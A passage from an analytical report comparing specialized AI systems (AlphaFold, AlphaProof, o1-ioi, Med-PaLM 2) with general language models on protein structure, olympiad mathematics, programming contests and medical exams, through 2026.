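Marcus counts AlphaFold as neurosymbolic, so some part of it should be symbolic. The most obviously separate, hand-written part is the final physical adjustment. But this step corrects physical flaws in the predicted structure without making it more accurate, so it can't explain much of AlphaFold's success.

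The software that finds and aligns related sequences for AlphaFold 2 is a better candidate for a symbolic component. It compares strings of letters using explicit procedures, and the network does badly when the software finds too few relatives. However, the software only gathers evidence. It finishes before the network starts and never proposes a structure, whereas AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine makes every deduction in the proof. If searching a database were enough to make a system neuro-symbolic, any language model that searches the web would also qualify.

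The built-in geometry is no more symbolic than convolution. The triangle updates and rigid pieces shape the network's calculations, and training adjusts the weights throughout.

Earlier systems fit the hybrid label better than AlphaFold 2 does. Their networks predicted the distances between amino acids, and a separate hand-made procedure assembled these into a structure. AlphaFold 2 replaced that procedure with a learned module. A few earlier networks had also predicted coordinates directly, but according to Jumper and colleagues, they were less accurate than the hand-crafted methods. Using a network for the whole prediction was therefore not enough, and the network's design also mattered.

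### Later networks with less built in

ESMFold, developed by researchers at Meta, replaced the alignment with a protein language model, a network trained to fill in missing amino acids much as a text model fills in missing words. Skipping the database search made ESMFold much faster, but it was generally less accurate than AlphaFold 2.

The research organization Biohub developed ESMFold2, the successor to ESMFold, and trained its underlying language model on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. The hypothesis is that a model trained on sequences from across all of life will learn the rules of protein folding. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open-source atlas, generated with ESMFold2, that greatly expands the known protein universe.

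These models omit the built-in step of aligning the target protein's relatives, but they still depend on the same kind of evolutionary data as AlphaFold 2. The largest database that AlphaFold 2 searched covered about 2.2 billion sequences, similar to the 2.8 billion in Biohub's training data. AlphaFold 2 looks up the relevant sequences for each protein, while a protein language model has to store what it needs in its weights.

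*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended the system to complexes of proteins with other molecules. AlphaFold 3 kept the alignment but gave it a smaller role, and it replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. During training, the program adds random noise to the atoms' positions, and the network learns to remove it. To make a prediction, the network starts from random positions and removes the noise in steps.

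*Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains that the new module needs no rigid pieces for amino acids, no side-chain angles and no special penalties for bad chemistry. The review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* says the redesign abandoned "almost everything that was believed to make AlphaFold2 successful". Those parts had also become an obstacle, because a drug molecule isn't made of amino acids and a system that describes everything in terms of amino acids can't easily handle one.

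*SimpleFold* (2025) went furthest by dropping the pair table and the triangle updates. It consists of general-purpose transformer blocks and learns by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. In the standard version of this method, training mixes an atom's true position x with a random position ε:

position at time t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

The atom is at the random position when t is 0 and at the true one when t is 1. The network is given the mixed positions and learns to predict x − ε, the movement from the random position to the true one. For example, if ε is 10 and x is 4 along one axis, the atom is at 7 halfway through, and the correct prediction is −6. To predict a new structure, the program starts from random positions and moves the atoms in small steps according to the network's predictions.

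SimpleFold's training does keep one protein-specific measure, which checks the distances between nearby atoms. Its developers call their largest version, with 3 billion weights, "competitive" on standard tests, a weaker claim than "best". They report that SimpleFold improves steadily with scale and argue that it can learn the symmetries of three-dimensional space from data.

This history looks a lot like Sutton's bitter lesson, in which built-in knowledge helps at first and then becomes unnecessary. The resemblance is limited, though, because later researchers could learn from AlphaFold 2's success and train on its predicted structures. A plain network that learns from those predictions benefits indirectly from the geometry DeepMind built in, just as the chess network trained on Stockfish's ratings benefited from search. To show that the built-in parts had never been needed, someone would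 have to train a plain network on the data available in 2020.

The newest CASP results don't favor simple systems either. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report by 毛 and 杨 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes the seventeenth contest, which ended in Rome in late 2026. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including the overall score for single protein chains. Its system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction engines in parallel, and selects the best of the structures they produce.

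The article relies on the supercomputer center's account and gives rankings without accuracy scores, so it doesn't show how large the team's lead was. Still, at least one of the leading systems of 2026 uses more machinery than AlphaFold 2 did.

### Physics or resemblance

A network could predict structures accurately without having learned the forces that produce them. Jumper and colleagues say that AlphaFold 2 learns to produce the structure most likely to appear in the public archive of laboratory structures. It can therefore predict the structures of proteins that fold only around a haem group, an iron-containing molecule like the one in myoglobin, without any information that the haem is there. Nothing in a physical simulation of the chain alone would make it leave the right gap. This ability is useful to biologists, but it comes from learning which structures laboratories usually find.

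Most recent tests of this question involve co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3 and Boltz, which predict how a protein fits together with a small molecule, called a ligand. This matters in drug design because most drugs are small molecules. AlphaFold 3's headline result, on a benchmark called PoseBusters, looks strong. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that the model placed 80.5% of ligands within 2 ångströms of the correct position, and 93.2% when given the location of the binding pocket. The paper also notes concerns that some test cases may have leaked into the training data.

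*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that accuracy correlates strongly with how similar a test case is to the training data, on every measure of success it used. Sometimes the models never generated the right position for the ligand, and sometimes they generated it but ranked a wrong one higher.

This correlation could arise because the most familiar kinds of complex are also the easiest to predict. The results in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* are harder to explain this way, because the experimenters altered the chemistry themselves. They took known complexes and changed either the amino acids in the binding pocket or the ligand, so that the ligand should no longer fit. A model that had learned the physics should then have moved the ligand. The models tested adapted a little in some cases, but they tended to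 leave the ligand where it had been, even when electrical charges or a lack of space clearly made this unfavorable.

A third study tested Boltz-2, which also predicts whether a molecule will bind to a protein. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* found that it rivaled or beat a computationally intensive physical simulation on one protein but did worse than a basic docking program on another. Boltz-2 did better when the true binders resembled molecules in a database that made up much of its training data. The researchers were presenting a physics-based alternative, so they had a reason to look for this weakness, but their result agrees with the other studies.

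These failures don't necessarily make the models useless for finding drugs. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* notes that AlphaFold 2's structures had looked worse than experimental ones when researchers used them to reproduce known binding positions. But researchers who searched for new ligands with each kind of structure found similar numbers, of similar quality.

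The evidence of memorization also applies much more to ligands than to single protein chains. AlphaFold 2 had plenty of structures and sequences to learn from, and it did well on thousands of newer chains. Data on ligands is scarce compared with the enormous number of possible molecules. Networks have done better where data is plentiful, which is what Marcus said about deep learning in 2018. This pattern is also compatible with the view that more data would solve the problem, and the benchmark study suggests several ways to get more.

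### What general language models can do

A chatbot that runs AlphaFold can return an excellent structure, but AlphaFold made the prediction. To measure what a language model can do by itself, researchers have to block its access to specialized networks. Two studies from late 2026 did this, and both found general models far behind the specialized ones.

OpenAI published the first on November 24. It let its models reason and write code but restricted their access to the internet and to specialized biology models. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* gives the results for predicting a complete structure as TM-scores, which run from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right.

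| Model | Average TM-score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.2 | 0.26 |
| OpenAI's unreleased research model | 0.38 |
| ESMFold2 | 0.93 |

The general models are improving quickly, but even their highest average score is well below what a correct fold would normally get. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* calls this a clear weakness.

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested 12 coding agents, language models that can write and run programs, on proteins from the 2024 CASP contest. The agents could not use any other neural network. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 without it. With the databases, agents nearly matched AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had a close template, but scored less than half as high as it did on proteins for which a search found no template.

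The agents were evidently best at adapting known structures, which was the main way to predict protein structures before the methods that led to AlphaFold. They were bad at recognizing their own successes. When an agent made two attempts, standard physics-based scores picked the better one barely more often than chance. Mathematical agents get much more reliable feedback from a proof checker.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that people have "totally underestimated" coding agents. A score of 56.9 without a folding network is surprising, but the gap on unfamiliar proteins better indicates whether agents could replace AlphaFold. The test wasn't blind, since its targets dated from 2024, though the low scores without databases suggest that the agents hadn't memorized many of the answers. No published CASP result appears to include a general language model predicting structures unaided.

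General models do much better at designing proteins than at predicting their structure. Design can be easier in one respect, because many designs may work, whereas a natural protein usually has one main shape to find. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 43.7% of designs by OpenAI's research model met the criteria of a benchmark for building proteins around a required feature, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialized model. On another set of design tasks, the research model scored 18.9% and the specialized model Proteina scored 17.1%. These figures come from OpenAI, whose study had not yet been peer reviewed, and the first comparison was preliminary.

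OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, also made 322 small proteins based on shapes from GPT-6.2, and 35 of them attached to their targets. But the process still depended on specialized models. One chose the amino acids for these shapes, and others helped select which candidates to make.

In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 chose the amino acids itself, and 123 proteins bound. HeadTopics reports that 38 of these shared only 30–50% of their sequence with the original protein, which makes simple copying less likely. But OpenAI hasn't said what biological data it trained the model on, and outside researchers told *Nature* that this makes it hard to tell whether the model was recalling training data or solving new problems.

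Language models can also build better specialized systems. *AgentFold* (2026) had a group of language-model agents propose changes to a small folding network based on ESMFold, write the code, fix its errors and test the results. After about 80 variants, their best network scored 7.5% higher on a measure of local accuracy than the best from a simpler method that used OpenAI's Codex to propose changes independently. The changes that worked reliably tended to give the network gentle, adjustable guidance early on. Altering the geometry directly often made training unstable.

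## Olympiad proofs: from AlphaProof to general reasoning models

General language models have largely caught up with specialized systems in olympiad mathematics, though they are still far behind at predicting protein structure. In 2024, AlphaProof needed hand-translated problems, the proof checker Lean and up to three days for a single proof. A year later, two language models wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the contest's time limits. By 2026, researchers had found a general model that could solve all six problems. Specialized systems now have an advantage only in writing proofs that a machine can check, and that advantage seems to be shrinking.

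### How AlphaProof looks for a proof

Lean keeps track of what a proof has established and what it still has to show. The user advances the proof with short commands called tactics. Suppose the goal is to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". One tactic assumes "P and Q", and another splits "Q and P" into two goals, Q and P. Two more tactics prove these from the assumption, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

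Hubert and colleagues turned theorem proving in Lean into a one-player game. The position is the current list of facts and goals, and the moves are tactics. AlphaProof's network, a transformer with 3 billion parameters, reads the position as text, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps the proof still needs. Go has a fixed list of legal moves, but a tactic can be almost any text, so the network writes several and Lean rejects the ones that don't work.

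AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, which rewards short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal, only the longest branch counts. Splitting a goal into two that need 1 and 9 more steps therefore loses 9 points, while splitting it into two that need 5 steps each loses 5, although both need 10 steps in total. This encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

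The tree search chooses tactics much as AlphaZero's chooses moves, by adding an exploration bonus to the value Q of each option. If the search estimates that a tactic leads to a proof in n steps, its value is

Q = γ^(n − 1)

where γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ were 0.9, a tactic that seemed to lead to a 3-step proof would get 0.81, and one that seemed to lead to a 10-step proof would get 0.39. After a split, the search favors the goal that looks hardest, because proving the easy goals is no use if the hard one turns out to be impossible.

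### Training on mistranslated problems and on the test itself

The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics, then from 300,000 examples of tactics in Mathlib, a library of Lean proofs written by people. Most of AlphaProof's ability came from the reinforcement learning that followed. AlphaZero could start every game from the same position, but a system that learns by trying to prove theorems needs a huge variety of them, which is why DeepMind needed the 80 million formal problems that Gemini had translated.

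Many of the translations were wrong. On a sample of 50 IMO problems, the final version of the translator got 60% right at the first attempt. But AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslated problem by proving or disproving it, and the network trained only on successes that Lean had checked. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips) and the reinforcement learning another 80,000.

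If a new problem resists the search, AlphaProof can train on that problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of it, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then runs its reinforcement learning on these variants and the original together. Hubert and colleagues compare this to the mathematician George Pólya's advice to work on related problems first. It is effective but very expensive:

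| Computing per problem | 258 past IMO problems, without geometry | 189 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest |
|---|---|---|
| Search for 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search for 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

DeepMind compared versions of AlphaProof's network from different stages of training, though it didn't publish a test of the network without Lean. The final version solved about 30% of the past IMO problems with 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search. All of them used Lean and tree search, so the improvement came from what the network had learned. This is better evidence for the network's importance than there was in olympiad geometry, where random points did about as well as AlphaGeometry's.

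Lean checked the results and also did some of the proving, because some of its tactics are small hand-written solvers. AlphaProof often used one that settles linear arithmetic questions by itself.

### The 2024 olympiad

DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training before the organizers released the 2024 problems. AlphaProof then solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, each after two to three days of training on variants of that problem. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems, which fits AlphaProof's record on past contests. With its largest compute budget, it had solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

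AlphaProof's most impressive success was Problem 6, which only five of the 609 human contestants solved. Timothy Gowers, one of the two mathematicians who marked the solutions, told Google DeepMind that the program's ability to find a non-obvious construction was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

A side experiment reported in the 2025 article by Hubert and colleagues weakens Marcus's complaint about the hand translation. During the contest, DeepMind's automatic translator correctly formalized Problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof solved, so human translators were probably not essential to its score. Human translation was also fallible, since the experts failed to formalize Problem 5 on the first day.

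More importantly, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python, proposed 500 candidate answers to each problem that asked for an answer. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6. A general model was therefore already doing part of the mathematics in 2024, although it needed AlphaProof to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

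### What OpenAI and Google said about 2025

Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's unreleased model each solved five of the six problems in 2025, scoring 35 points without tools or internet access. The programmer Simon Willison thought this much more impressive than the 2024 result, because a single model had solved the problems in the allotted time and nobody had to translate them first.

Both companies presented their models as general but described their preparation differently. OpenAI said it had used general-purpose methods and done very little work specific to the olympiad. According to Profit's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad*, OpenAI credited the result to extra computing power during the test, which let the model explore many lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said this was expensive but didn't give the cost.

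The Express Tribune reported that Google contrasted its "general-purpose" model with the specialized systems of the year before. But in an announcement that Willison quotes, Google also said it had given Gemini a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, along with "some general hints and tips on how to approach IMO problems".

Google's preparation resembles a human contestant's and is tiny compared with AlphaProof's 80 million formal problems, but it still makes the result less clearly general than the word "general-purpose" suggests. OpenAI's description sounds more general, but "very little" could include substantial preparation, and outsiders couldn't test the model. We therefore can't safely conclude that OpenAI's model was less specialized than Google's.

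The two companies' equal scores also came from different marking processes. IMO graders marked Google's solutions, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points and called the proofs clear, according to Dawn. OpenAI did not formally enter and had three former medalists mark its work. According to The Sizzle, Dolinar also said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used or whether people had helped.

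An IMO marker gives a less flattering account in the post *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*. At the closing party, company representatives walked around with laptops and asked markers to evaluate solutions on the spot. Markers usually follow confidential marking schemes and confer with each other to keep scores consistent. The marker adds that no formal agreement governed the AI entries. The companies published the five proofs, so any mathematician could check them, and nothing in this account suggests they were wrong. It is less certain how the models produced the proofs and how much help they had.

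### Epoch AI's objection

Two language models had now scored 35 points, compared with 28 for AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 the year before. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that these scores didn't show that language models had caught up with the specialized systems, let alone overtaken them, because the 2025 problems were a poor test.

The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. His scale runs from 5 for the easiest IMO problems to 50 for those he calls "brutal". AlphaProof's hardest success in 2024 had a rating of 40. The 2025 ratings were:

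| 2025 problem | Topic | Difficulty | Result for the two language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

The models solved all five problems rated 25 or lower and failed the only other one, which was rated 50. No problem was rated close to 40, so the models had no chance to match AlphaProof's best result at that level. This was bad luck, because only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems in that period were rated 50.

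Epoch AI also read the proofs and found little that earlier models couldn't have done. The obvious approach of trying prime numbers works on Problem 3, the hardest one the models solved. On Problem 1, a person can see that removing a line along one side of a triangle leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to show it. Epoch AI did credit them with reliability, since each had only one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

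The objection is sound, but it shows only that the comparison was inconclusive, and it favors neither kind of system. Epoch AI notes that a formal system built by the company Harmonic, which writes machine-checkable proofs as AlphaProof does, solved the same five problems in 2025. The formal system and the language models therefore tied on the only contest that both kinds of system attempted that year.

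Epoch AI also reports results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the contest and which did not have the special preparation. Given several attempts and a procedure for choosing between them, it solved Problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5. A professor at UCLA claimed to have reached gold level with the same model by having it check and revise its own proofs. Nobody had independently verified this at the time, but it suggested that special training might not be necessary.

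### The 2026 olympiad

In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each claimed a perfect score of 42. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42. After the students had finished, the companies received the problems and had to submit solutions by a deadline. According to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Xiaohongshu said the rules banned hints, edits and choosing between several answers from the model.

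These scores are probably genuine, but the evidence for them comes mainly from the companies. Xiaohongshu said the IMO's organizers arranged the marking of its solutions, and Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) treats both companies' results as official. None of the three articles quotes anyone from the IMO confirming the scores. NVIDIA's account of its own entry does say official IMO graders marked AI submissions in 2026, so the process Xiaohongshu describes evidently existed. But neither company behind these scores has published enough detail to show how specialized its system was, how much computing it used or how many attempts it made.

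The investor Deedy Das also reported perfect scores for four other systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jurnalul points out that Das ran this test himself and had AI agents mark the answers, a difference that much of the press ignored.

NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* describes a system that works entirely in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool. Three versions of one language model write 384 proofs for each problem. Two of the versions then each judge every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 verdicts are favorable. If no proof passes, the models use the criticisms to revise the best ones, for up to eight rounds.

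The system scored 30 points, one above the cutoff for gold, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Its own AI judges had estimated about 32 points. A separate panel of models made nearly the same estimate, because it also gave too much credit to the proofs of Problems 3 and 6. NVIDIA's researchers suspect that AI judges share a blind spot. If they are right, a perfect score from AI judges is least trustworthy on the hardest problems, which matter most here.

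*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) provides the best evidence about general models. It tests five of them on the 2026 problems, which the organizers released after all five had finished training. Each model ran in its own company's coding agent and in AutoFyn, the report's own system. A proof earned seven points if it was complete and none if it left an essential step unproved. A different leading model checked each proof, and three past IMO medalists reviewed that model's reports.

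Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both settings. The researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate its score in Anthropic's own agent, because a perfect score left no room for their own system to improve on it. The surrounding software mattered much more for weaker models. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its company's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. But none of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs.

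This test has weaknesses too. The medalists reviewed the AI's reports instead of marking every proof from scratch, and a coding agent can run programs, which the 2025 models could not do. But Fable 5 is a general model, and the test required no hand translation or days of training on each problem.

### Have language models now matched AlphaProof?

To answer Epoch AI's objection on its own terms, a language model has to solve a new problem about as hard as the one rated 40. The number of contestants who solved each problem roughly indicates whether the 2026 contest had one. Seven contestants had perfect scores in 2026, so at least seven solved each problem. Only five solved Problem 6 in 2024, in a slightly smaller contest. By this measure, the hardest 2026 problem was at least slightly easier than Problem 6, AlphaProof's greatest success, and may have been quite a bit easier.

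However, matching a specialist also depends on how consistently a system succeeds, and here the language models look stronger. AlphaProof solved 58.3% of past IMO problems outside geometry with its largest budget. If it had an independent 58.3% chance on each of five such problems, its chance of solving all five would be

0.583⁵ ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. This is only a rough guide, because AlphaProof was much better at some subjects than others and contests vary in difficulty. But it suggests that solving every problem in a new contest, as Fable 5 did, would have been unusual for AlphaProof even with AlphaGeometry 2 handling the geometry.

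General models had therefore probably caught up with the 2024 version of AlphaProof at solving olympiad problems by the summer of 2026. A direct comparison would be better evidence, but DeepMind doesn't appear to have published results for AlphaProof on the 2026 problems, and current language models may have seen solutions to the 2024 ones.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Lean checked every step of AlphaProof's proofs, so nobody had to trust the system or a human marker. A higher score doesn't give that assurance. Proofs that Lean can check have been much harder for general models to write.

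*LEAP* (June 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on Lean versions of 60 olympiad-style problems. With 128 attempts at each, the model proved 20.0% of the easier problems and 3.3% of the harder ones. It did no better when given a correct proof in ordinary language and asked only to translate it into Lean. The paper concludes that the model already had the mathematical ability and that its difficulty was in writing valid Lean.

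That result makes the specialists' lead look large, but Gemini was working without much help. Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Magenta*, built a system that divides the work between several models and uses Lean's error messages:

1. A language model solves the problem in ordinary language and commits to an answer.
2. A second model writes the problem and the answer as a statement in Lean.
3. A judge, also a language model, checks that the statement means the same as the original problem.
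4. Another model writes a Lean proof, using the solution from step 1 as a plan.
5. If Lean rejects the proof, the judge decides whether the mathematics or the Lean code is at fault and sends the problem back to the right place.

In one example, the first model gave an answer containing π⁷ instead of the correct π⁶. The proof failed, the judge attributed the failure to a mathematical error, and the model corrected its answer.

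The system produced Lean-checked proofs for all six problems of the 2026 IMO. Leang and colleagues emphasize that the model in step 1, K2-Horizon-7B, has only 7 billion weights. That understates the scale of the system, which also used a 32-billion-weight translator, a separate judge and Leanstral, a model specialized for Lean proofs. Lean's feedback helped. When the researchers discarded the error messages and instead made 8 to 16 fresh attempts at each problem, the system proved only one of the six.

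They also replaced the specialized models with OpenAI's general GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the results on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American contest that asks for numerical answers. The general model was better at translating problems into Lean. It produced an acceptable statement on its first try for about 66% of the problems, compared with 42% for the specialized model, and it finished the whole set within 6 tries per problem, while the specialized model needed about 120.

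GPT-5.6 Sol and Leanstral both wrote successful proofs for every problem. Leanstral's proofs were about half as long, and it solved 42% of the problems without submitting a failed proof to the judge, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Leanstral made hundreds or thousands of calls to its own tools for each problem, and when the researchers counted these, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared more efficient. Neither comparison is complete, because OpenAI doesn't reveal how much work its model does internally.

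Leanstral and a strong general model that could learn from Lean's error messages both scored 100% on the AIME, so Leanstral had no lead in accuracy. But the AIME is much easier than the IMO, and these scores can't show which would do better on harder proofs. Specialized systems may still be ahead there. Leang and colleagues cite a formal system that solves 70.0% of the full Putnam collection, more than AlphaProof's 56.1% on part of it, but they give no score for a general model on the same problems.

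Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original question, whichever kind of model wrote the statement. When Leang and colleagues reran the 30 AIME problems without the judge from step 3, Lean accepted proofs for 11, and 5 of those had the wrong answer. Those 5 proofs were valid, but the statements they proved differed from the contest problems. With the judge in place, no accepted proof had a wrong answer, so the system's guarantee depends partly on how a language model interprets the problem. This risk didn't arise for AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad, because human experts wrote its formal statements.

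## How often and how soon general models caught up

By late 2026, general models had probably caught up with the first specialized systems at olympiad proofs, but not at chess or protein structure. These three famous cases are too few to show how often general models catch up or how long it takes. Programming contests, medicine and several kinds of scientific data provide more cases, but how many count as catching up depends on what qualifies as a general model and as matching a specialized system.

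### Rules for counting

The target in each case is the specialist's original result, because specialists keep improving. A language model that played as well as the AlphaZero of 2017 would count as having caught up, even if today's Stockfish could still beat it. Each task can then have one of five outcomes:

- Matched unaided, if the model produced the result alone.
- Matched with tools, if it could run code, look things up, or rely on other software to choose among its answers.
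- Matched after task-specific training, if developers first trained it for that task.
- Not matched, if general models took a comparable test and did worse.
- Not tested, if nobody has published an adequate comparison.

Whether general models have caught up can depend on how "general" is defined. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes AlphaFold 3, so by that standard a general model was predicting protein structures extremely well in 2024. If a general model has to serve many unrelated purposes, as a chatbot does, then none has matched AlphaFold 2 yet.

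Other definitions of generality have stranger results. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) considers three measures, including the number of purposes a system has and the revenue it earns. The number of purposes depends on how someone describes them. When a language model translates posts on a social network, its purpose could be social media, translation or predicting the next word. The revenue measure, which the paper attributes to a leaked document from OpenAI and Microsoft, would make Google's advertising software more general than any language model.

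El-Mhamdi and his colleagues prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide where one task ends and another begins. A language model that officially offers only next-word prediction would have one task by this count. For the outcomes below, this report keeps the looser definition, under which a chatbot is general and AlphaFold 3 is not.

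### Programming contests

OpenAI built a specialist for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, and overtook it with a more general model within months. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes both systems. The specialist, o1-ioi, began as OpenAI's reasoning model o1. OpenAI gave it more reinforcement learning on programming problems and designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit:

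1. The system splits each problem into the subtasks that earn points, and the model writes 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. The model also writes programs that generate 256 test inputs. The system groups together all the solutions that give identical outputs on these tests.
3. The system scores each group using a learned estimate of quality and penalties for failed tests.
4. It submits up to 50 programs per problem from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

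Under the same rules as the human contestants, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have earned 156 points on average. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal cutoff of about 360. The model had therefore written many good programs that the selection procedure failed to pick.

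OpenAI then gave the same problems to o3, without splitting them into subtasks. o3 generated 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation to generate. With this simple rule, o3 scored 396 points. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work. For some problems, it wrote a simple but slow program and used it to check the answers from its faster solution.

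The ratings from simulated contests on CodeForces, a competitive programming website, show how much each change helped:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that failed public tests | 2,092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2,214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8th |

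The extra training on programming added 134 points, and the hand-designed selection added another 407. OpenAI's next general model then scored 510 points higher than the specialist with both additions. If these ratings work like Elo ratings, the general model's expected score against that specialist would be about 95%.

OpenAI ran the o3 test itself, after the contest, although it says the model's training data predated the problems. A larger problem is that o3 also had more reinforcement learning than o1, so its victory shows that a newer general model overtook an older specialist, not that specialization no longer helps. OpenAI didn't report what o3 would have scored with the full selection procedure.

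General models did even better in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, OpenAI entered a group of general reasoning models without training any of them for the contest. The best of them had just reached gold-medal level in mathematics. The Decoder reports that only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher.

Specialization is still useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached the gold level with the freely downloadable model gpt-oss-120b by generating many programs, then grouping and ranking them with a purpose-built procedure. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model that scored 130 points on the 2025 contest before any special preparation.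 Training on worked solutions raised its score to 280, reinforcement learning to 291, and then five rounds of revising its programs to 468, above the gold cutoff of 438.3.

### Medical exams and doctors' questions

In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2 had the best results on several sets of medical exam questions. Google had trained it on medical questions, and answering one question could take up to 44 calls to the model. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to beat it with GPT-4 without changing GPT-4's weights. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner.

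The Medprompt method changes the prompt GPT-4 receives. GPT-4 first explains its reasoning on practice questions with known answers, and the software discards any explanation that led to a wrong answer. For each new question, the software finds the five most similar practice questions and adds them to the prompt with their explanations. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the choices in a different order each time, and the software selects the most common answer.

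On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five ordinary examples and 90.2% with a prompting method called Medprompt. Across nine sets of questions, GPT-4 with five examples trailed Med-PaLM 2 on seven, tied on one and led by a tenth of a point on the other. With Medprompt, GPT-4 led on eight and tied on the ninth.

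Nori and colleagues added the parts of Medprompt one at a time. The explanations contributed 3.4 percentage points, while the examples and the shuffled voting contributed 2.2 each. They caution that a different order could have changed these numbers. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 did better with explanations it had written itself (86.9%) than with explanations that clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2 (83.8%).

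Medprompt had help from practice questions and software to find the relevant ones, but Med-PaLM 2 had also learned from such questions, through training. A more serious concern is that GPT-4 may have seen the test questions before. Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset while they developed the method, and GPT-4 scored 91.3% on that part and 90.6% on the rest. This suggests that they hadn't tailored the prompts to particular questions, but it doesn't show what was in GPT-4's training data. An earlier test had found no sign of memorization, though the team admits that such tests can't rule it out.

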